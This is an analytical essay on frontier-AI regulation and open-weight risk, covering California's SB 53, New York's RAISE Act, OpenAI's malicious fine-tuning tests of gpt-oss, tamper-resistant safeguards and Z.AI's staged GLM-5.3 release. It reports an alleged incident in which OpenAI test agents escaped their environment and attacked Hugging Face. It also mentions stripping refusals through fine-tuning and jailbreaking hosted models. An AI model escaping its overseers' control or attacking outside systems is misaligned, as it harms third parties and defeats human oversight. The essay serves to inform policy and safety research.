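| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration |

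The basic transparency report gives only the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, which many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security.

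In both states, the attorney general can seek the main penalties only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report, but neither law sets a penalty for failing to do so.

These laws also cover models that a developer keeps in-house. The developer's framework must address the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model gets around oversight there. The public learns less about internal use than about a release, because the summaries developers send to the state are confidential. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report when they give a model to outsiders whose main purpose is to evaluate it, but they do when they give it to a few vetted customers for their own work.

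### Developers set the thresholds and must then keep to them

A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. It must also cover safeguards, outside evaluators, and how the developer reviews its assessments before deciding to deploy. Neither law sets a threshold or specifies what should happen when a model crosses one, but a developer that fails to comply with its published framework is in violation.

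Suppose developers A and B each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A's framework rules out publishing the weights of such a model, but A publishes them anyway. B's framework promises only that senior staff will weigh the risks and benefits of each release. They do so, and B publishes the weights. A has broken the law and B apparently has not, although both releases create the same danger.

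This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. They can also change their frameworks, and a large developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this lets a company relax a threshold, release a model under the new rule and publish its justification up to a month later. The company would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, and both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

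### Neither law distinguishes open weights from API access

In both laws, deploying a model means giving a third party access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An API mainly offers use and combination with other software, while a download offers all four, but both count as deployment and trigger the same report. SB 53 mentions the "open-source community" once, among the groups that California's Department of Technology must hear from when it reviews the law's definitions. Kembery and colleagues complained that legislation ignores access modes, and that is still true of these two laws.

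The closest either law comes to distinguishing open-weight from hosted models is the framework's cybersecurity topic, which covers protection of "unreleased model weights". That duty ends when the developer publishes the model's weights. Other duties still formally apply, but they fit hosted models much better.

Incident reporting is the clearest example. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one occurred. A company that has published the weights has no logs of their use, so it may learn of an incident from the news or not at all. Neither law expressly requires it to look for incidents. Hochul's signing terms, reproduced in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allowed a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party to "describe limitations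 on the frontier developer's knowledge". The amendment, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause, though it doesn't prohibit a developer from explaining what it doesn't know.

The definition of a critical safety incident also treats published weights differently, probably by accident. It includes unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. If someone steals a model and uses it to poison ten people, the developer must report it. If the poisoner instead alters a copy that the developer published under a permissive licence, the developer may have nothing to report, because it authorised the modification and ten deaths fall short of the catastrophic threshold.

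Developers must publish a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model. As in the EU's code, this leaves a gap for staged release, because a developer that publishes unchanged weights six months after an API launch does not need a new report. But if the original report relied on server-side filters, leaving it uncorrected could amount to a misleading statement, so a careful developer would publish a new one.

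California legislators had already debated copies outside the developer's control in 2024, when they considered SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics objected that nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, and the final text limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls. Developers could meet this narrower duty, but it did not cover published copies. The bill would also have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 contains neither a shutdown duty nor compulsory audits.

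### New York's bar on unreasonable risk

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went beyond disclosure by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition did not mention access mode, but a court applying it could have asked whether it was reasonable to publish a model's weights when an API would have met most of the same needs.

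The amendment repeals the entire original article and replaces it with one that does not contain the prohibition. It also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's SB 53 does protect employees who work on critical safety risks and report dangers.

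New York still prohibits large developers from deploying a frontier model without a current registration. The registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's risks. In both states' laws, proportionality appears only in the legislature's statement of intent. In nearly identical words, each legislature states that safety will depend in part on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Kembery and colleagues could now cite two statutes that accept the principle, but neither requires developers to follow it.

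### Whether disclosure leads to proportionate decisions

The case for disclosure rests on how little anyone knows about where the thresholds should be. A threshold fixed by statute could soon be out of date, and a bad one could block useful releases. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, and SB 53 seeks to carry out its recommendations. A California Assembly analysis calls the result a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. According to the preamble to SB 53, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Under the law, outsiders can compare the frameworks, employees can report breaches, and the state can enforce compliance. Incident reports may also provide evidence for stricter rules later. Smaller developers face few burdens, and open release remains lawful.

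These gains depend on someone being able to correct a bad decision after reading about it. The transparency report may come out on the same day as the model. Critics who read it can still press the developer of a hosted model to change course, but thousands of people may already have copies of published weights by then. Disclosure is therefore weakest for open weights, where a sound decision before release matters most. Requiring developers to publish the report some weeks before the weights would help, and the state would not have to choose a threshold.

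The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, although several violations could add up. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, suggests another limit. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and refused to give investigators the details. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working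 on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it.

The complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. Many such episodes may not be reportable under SB 53, which treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The models were still in testing, so no rule about release would have stopped the attack.

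### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. New York opened registration in the autumn, and its attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

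Governor Hochul said in September that New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI oversight office make rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, so a kill switch requirement would probably need new legislation. It would also revive the dispute over SB 1047 and downloaded copies.

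Congress could override both laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

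A September draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws, but it would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This blocking power would be a federal version of the outside check on deployment that New York dropped. Congress has enacted neither draft.

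## OpenAI's gpt-oss and testing open weights for the worst case

California and New York leave developers to judge whether a model is safe enough to publish. OpenAI had to make that judgement in 2025 about gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its first two open-weight language models since 2019. In July it postponed the release to run more safety tests, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. It published the weights on 5 August under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The model fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory, so an attacker would not need a data centre to run it.

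Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before deciding whether to release it.

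### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

OpenAI calls the method malicious fine-tuning. It assumes the attacker has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing. It also assumes the attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because one who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

The team first trained a version that almost never refused an unsafe request and still did well on general science questions. The team then trained one copy further on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. It used the in-house tools OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. The team published only an outline of the approach and kept the modified weights private. It did not try to maximise the model's ability to speed up AI research, because it judged gpt-oss far from dangerous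 in that area and expected that a modest amount of extra training would change little.

OpenAI used its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as the standard. Under it, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below High, so the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests as an upper reference point. To see what attackers could already download, the team also tested three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

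### What the tests found

The table gives the biology scores in per cent, taken from Papernotes' automated summary of the paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The expert scores come from OpenAI's documents.

| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Best of the three open models | o3 without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 80 for the experts' most common answer; 63 for an expert at the 80th percentile | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 |
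| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA: explaining what went wrong in a published lab procedure | 54 for the consensus; 42 for the median expert | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for unpublished procedures | 36.4 at the 80th percentile | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 |

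For the first row, Wallace and colleagues write that fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first. A gap that small would not change the conclusion, whichever model is ahead.

The long-answer test shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to what an open model can do once retrained. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored far above the experts. But on laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored well below the experts even after the targeted training. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

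Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity. The specially trained model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network intrusions unaided. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

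OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though Wallace and colleagues wrote that it might add a small amount of new biological capability.

### What the outside reviewers could check

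OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty lab procedures and a troubleshooting test whose answers were not online.

METR (2025) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the sixth, a call for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

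That omission matters because outsiders can't tell how much room OpenAI left for error without knowing which comparison with experts counted. According to METR, o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, which left ProtocolQA as the main evidence that it was below High. On the test of hands-on knowledge, gpt-oss beat an expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts' consensus answer.

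### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's reasoning relies partly on marginal risk, which is how much releasing a model adds to the risk from the tools people already have. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for this idea. A dangerous model can have a marginal risk near zero if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

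The case for releasing gpt-oss then runs as follows:

1. No realistic attacker could make gpt-oss much more dangerous than OpenAI's own fine-tuned versions.
2. Those versions are no more capable overall than o3, which is below High.
3. They add little to what people can already do with other open models.
4. A model that is below High and adds little is worth releasing for its benefits.
5. So OpenAI may publish the weights.

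OpenAI leaves premise 4 mostly implicit. Its model card describes benefits, such as cheap and private medical AI, but doesn't weigh them against an estimate of the added risk. Premise 2 is about absolute risk. If it is true and OpenAI has put the High threshold in the right place, premise 3 is reassuring but not essential. Once a model does reach High, premise 3 becomes essential, because the developer's only remaining defence is that others have already released something similar.

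### Which models belong in the baseline

The result of a marginal-risk test depends on what else is available at the time. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the assessment, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. If OpenAI had finished testing before those two releases, the same weights would have counted as a larger advance.

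Part of the comparison is cautious, because OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But gpt-oss had its largest lead in laboratory troubleshooting, where even the version without extra training beat all three open rivals on TroubleshootingBench by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI had found that models were furthest behind experts at debugging lab procedures. If that gap is what holds novices back, an average across four tests understates the marginal risk.

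Closed models are hard to include in the baseline because nobody outside OpenAI could simply use an o3 that never refused. Wallace and colleagues treat this version of o3 as an upper estimate of what someone could get by jailbreaking the hosted model or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. That person would still risk being discovered and banned, while someone running gpt-oss on their own hardware would not. The o3 without refusals therefore works as a ceiling for premise 2, but it shouldn't count towards premise 3 because it overstates what attackers could already do.

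The baseline also depends on the attacker. A state laboratory may gain nothing from a model that would help a novice a great deal. Zhang complains that developers often leave such assumptions implicit, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's paper describes its attacker in more detail than Zhang's criticism would suggest, but it assumes a well-funded expert while using a threshold based on help to novices. That makes sense for an upper limit, since a novice could download a model that an expert had modified.

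Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to marginal risk than in earlier OpenAI releases because nobody can intervene effectively once the weights are public. This inability to intervene is a reason to demand a wider safety margin, but it does not make the comparison with other models more relevant.

  

Wallace and colleagues compare gpt-oss with other models, but they also leave out a comparison with the same model behind an API, which is the option a developer most needs to consider. Their results therefore can't show how much risk OpenAI would have avoided by hosting gpt-oss instead of releasing its weights.

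### Small steps add up

Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, the best open model scores 60, and developers consider an increase of 3 points negligible. If each new release adds 3 points, the best open model will score 81 after seven releases. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added almost nothing, because each compared its model only with the previous release. In general, n releases that each add just under a tolerance t can together add almost n × t, and nobody can take back the earlier models.

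Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's premise 2 does so, because a fixed threshold stops the series no matter where it started. But this protects the public only if the threshold stays fixed, and OpenAI has not published its threshold. Another solution is to leave other AI models out of the baseline, as California's SB 53 does when it discounts information that is already public.

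Holding back a single release is sometimes pointless if a rival will publish anyway, but this is a weak reason for a general policy. Every developer can give the same reason, and the rival's model is often in the baseline only because its developer reasoned the same way.

### Later attackers will have better tools

Premise 1 is the hardest to test, because OpenAI measured what it could achieve in 2025, but the weights will remain available indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents used simple tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing work among several agents. They also did not try adding back the biological texts that OpenAI filtered out of the original training data.

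METR notes that OpenAI's threat model also excluded attackers who build on someone else's retraining. If a biology start-up heavily retrained gpt-oss for legitimate work and published the result, an attacker could start from the improved version for free. Later attackers can also use stronger models to produce training examples, much as OpenAI used o3 to write the faulty lab procedures for its own test.

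These points weaken the claim about absolute risk more than the claim about marginal risk. An attacker with the better tools of late 2026 would probably start from a newer open model, so gpt-oss matters less each year even as its modified versions improve. Attackers will choose the strongest open model first, so its developer needs a wider safety margin than the developer of a mid-ranked model.

### The case for permitting open models by default

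AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published a few weeks after gpt-oss, objects to the practice of keeping open models less capable than closed ones. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It also argues that those who want a restriction should have to produce evidence that people can be reasonably confident in, as they would for restrictions on speech or electricity.

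The commentary holds that the evidence of catastrophic risk was too thin to meet this standard. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found experts divided on loss of control and unsure how AI would affect the balance between cyber attackers and defenders. Many parties besides the developer can also prevent harm. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and software firms can fix flaws in their products.

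The drawbacks of restriction are fairly certain. If the most capable models are all closed, everyone else has to rent them from a few companies and can't inspect them, adapt them or keep data private from the provider. By the commentary's count, developers had already shared more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells the processors on which people run open models, but the argument about concentration holds regardless of that interest.

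The main difficulty is that strong evidence of harm may arrive only after a model's weights are published, when a restriction can no longer achieve much. With a hosted model, a government can wait for signs of harm and then act. Evaluations before release don't fully solve the problem for open weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A rule that restricts only models confidently shown to be dangerous would therefore permit many models whose danger nobody has been able to measure.

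Some of the commentary's factual claims are also out of date, including the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. When it was published, OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, and in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang reports. Neither proves real-world harm, but open models follow the closed frontier within months, so a policy for open weights has to work for capabilities like these.

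The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The commentary accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, and it would let governments require outside evaluations and a documented release decision. *Beyond the Binary* asks for openness where developers can manage the risks, and for public investment in monitoring and responding to misuse. Developers could be required to run a worst-case test and still be free to publish unless it shows a problem. The remaining dispute is over what to do when the test is inconclusive. Publishing seems reasonable for a model well behind the best open ones, because it would add little risk even if the test had missed a problem. The developer of a model that would lead the field should start with an API, since it can still publish the weights later.

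In the United States, the government may not run such a test on open-weight models, which need it most. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the government's voluntary review apparently excludes these models and argues that it should cover them.

### Few developers test in proportion to the risk

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the risk factors specific to open weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and review the evaluation practices for 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

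A model family can fail this review and still be harmless, but when so few developers test in a way that suits open weights, outsiders have little basis for telling which families are harmless. The finding also undermines premise 3 of the marginal-risk argument, because a developer may be comparing its model with released models whose worst case nobody has measured.

Cost is probably part of the explanation. Few developers have OpenAI's training tools or can spend a million dollars imitating an attacker. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, offers a simpler open-source test that compares a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards intact and with them removed. In trials on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size. A developer could run this kind of test first and do expensive fine-tuning only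 if the result is worrying, much as Mougan and colleagues suggest for cyber evaluations.

Even a well-funded developer has no settled method for estimating a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists doing this rigorously as an unsolved problem.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

OpenAI assumed that people would remove gpt-oss's refusals, and the Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release. If developers could build safeguards that resisted removal, they could publish more capable models at the same level of risk.

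The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found that, as of late 2025, the published weights of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 1 had no tamper-resistant safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences but test them against different attacks and measure success differently, so it is hard to say which works best.

One approach is to attack the model repeatedly during training so that it learns to keep its safeguards. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one such method, PATCHER, which beat earlier defences on models of several sizes and preserved the models' ability to learn harmless tasks. The study suggests that fine-tuning on general instruction data may interfere with the protection more than fine-tuning on mathematics data does, possibly because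 general instruction data looks more like the data an attacker would use. If so, a user could weaken the safeguards by accident. The study leaves defence against a wider range of training settings to future work, and a real attacker can try as many settings as they like.

Another approach is to lock part of the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the developer freezes or encrypts a small set of safety-critical weights and leaves the rest open to fine-tuning. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the locked part, because doing so costs far more than ordinary fine-tuning. This is a large exclusion for fully published weights, since anyone who holds the whole file can change any part of it. The cost argument may hold for casual users, but an attacker with the seven-figure budget OpenAI considered could afford to try.

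Neither defence overturns Casper and colleagues' view that tamper resistance can only make an attack more laborious. A defence that raised the cost of an attack from $200 to $2,000 would deter many casual users but not a funded group. Once one person had paid the $2,000 and shared the result, it would deter nobody. In its risk estimate, a developer should count such a defence only against attackers whose budgets are no larger than those used to test it.

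### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has learned. A developer can instead filter that information out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has more to teach the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards before training. According to the Singapore Consensus, the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

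According to Casper and colleagues, filtering also took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. But the filter discarded many harmless documents. A developer may also discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It reused the filter it had built for GPT-4o to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut in biology data. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally.

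This doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues' result, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, and the comparison isn't controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that the benefit of filtering probably depends on the details of the filter. In the studies they review, filtering out whole fields of science or engineering produced more durable safeguards, but filtering out narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity did not. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter succeeded and another failed.

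Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing information. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology model to removing refusals and adding a browser, which lets a model look up what it never learned. Filtering should therefore help most when the missing knowledge is hard to find or takes practice to apply. Developers need to test a filtered model with a browser attached, or they will overestimate how much protection filtering provides.

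In cybersecurity, filtering may not be an option. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, and Casper and colleagues list how to separate the two as an open question. A developer that removed this material would risk making its model worse at programming and defence, two of the main reasons people download open models.

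## Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and the staged release of open weights

Z.AI, a Chinese developer, faced the cybersecurity problem in August 2026 with its new model, GLM-5.3. The model had become much better at attacking software as it got better at writing it, so Z.AI could not easily leave out the ability to attack. The company had published the weights of the previous version, GLM-5.2, and planned to publish GLM-5.3's as well. It decided to give access first to selected security partners, then to customers through a hosted version, and to publish the weights last.

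### Eleven days from announcement to download

| Date in 2026 | What Z.AI did | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Announced the model and its cyber scores, and put off the weights for about two weeks | Selected partners, in controlled environments |
| Between the two dates | Offered a hosted version | Subscribers and API customers |
| 25 August | Published the weights, the licence and a model card | Anyone with enough hardware |

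Z.AI said it needed the two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, Z.AI released the weights three days before its deadline.

The hosted stage closely followed the partner stage and may have overlapped with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article written before the weights came out, lists the model as available through Z.AI's API and subscriptions from $18 a month. Anyone willing to pay could therefore use GLM-5.3 within days. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI planned to restrict only the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, under a "trusted access" programme.

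That restriction could last beyond the hosted stage only if Z.AI removed those functions from the published weights, and it apparently did not. The model card released with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, lists the same hacking scores as the announcement. Z.AI had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and users can undo it with further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people modify or use the public weights.

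According to noze, the licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word. It adds one control, a Z.AI security review that companies must first pass if they sell access to hosted models and have more than $10 billion in annual revenue. These companies are unlikely attackers and are the best able to filter and log what their customers do, while a criminal who runs the model privately needs no review.

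Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the plain MIT licence. People had been using it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.AI confirmed what it was. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. The full model's card has no cyber scores for Flash, although Flash needs less hardware and had more downloads.

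### What Z.AI tested and what it published

Z.AI published scores on three cybersecurity tests. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software and confirm them, and it was the most demanding of the three evaluations that Mougan and colleagues compared. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 (open) | Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (closed) | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
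|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, % of 1,507 tasks | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, average % over 41 tasks | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 with a six-hour budget | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym made headlines, but all eight models on the card scored between 77 and 85, so the test no longer separates strong models well. On the attack tests, which do separate them, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores and finished well ahead of Kimi K3 but far behind the closed models. The ExploitGym comparison is loose because, according to noze, Z.AI adjusted the time limits for each model's speed and took the closed models' results from elsewhere.

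Sources disagree about which Anthropic model the table describes. The model card names Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the public with cyber safeguards. Baptista and Chen name Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. This affects any estimate of marginal risk, because a criminal can subscribe to Fable but can't sign up for Mythos.

Axios reports that Z.AI deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI's own account, which calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, is therefore only partly right. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.AI rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew further than the company intended. A developer that trains a model in defensive skills should therefore expect it to gain some of the matching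 offensive skills, and test for them before announcing a release date.

The model card documents GLM-5.3's capabilities in detail but contains no evidence that publishing the weights was safe. It has no results from the security assessment that was the reason for the delay. It doesn't report how often the model refused malicious requests, what the partners found, or how dangerous the model became after hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI had measured for gpt-oss.

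Z.AI published evidence that the model family is useful to defenders. At launch it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reported that Z.AI rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high severity. Z.AI also started an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to its models.

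### A normal delay with a new reason

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing-based AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. He took this as a sign that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated.

Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an industry analyst's essay, says Chinese developers typically wait 10 to 14 days and attributes most such delays today to commercial motives. Dataconomy reported that Z.AI had also given GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers before publishing its weights. A company with no safety concerns might have followed much the same schedule, so the timing alone doesn't show whether Z.AI used the delay for serious testing.

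Competitors and governments reacted to GLM-5.3 as a possible threat. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. DeepLearning.AI's article suggests the alarm may be exaggerated, citing a joint test of Kimi K3 by the US and UK AI safety institutes in July. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, tested without safeguards, did so on an average of 20. But the July test is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's table, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

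Hugging Face's experience is the best evidence on the other side. While under attack, the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate the OpenAI breach because the safeguards on leading closed American models made them refuse to help.

### Kimi K3, released a month earlier

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). If Wagner is right that Z.AI's justification was the first of its kind, Moonshot had not publicly cited safety as a reason for any gap between launching the model and releasing its weights.

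Kimi K3's size and licence limit its use without any vetting of users. RedMonk considers the model too large to run locally in practice, and Moonshot gave it a more restrictive licence than its predecessor. Neither would stop a well-funded attacker, who can rent hardware and ignore the licence. But according to Z.AI's figures, Kimi K3 was much less capable of building attacks than GLM-5.3, so Moonshot had less reason than Z.AI to delay release.

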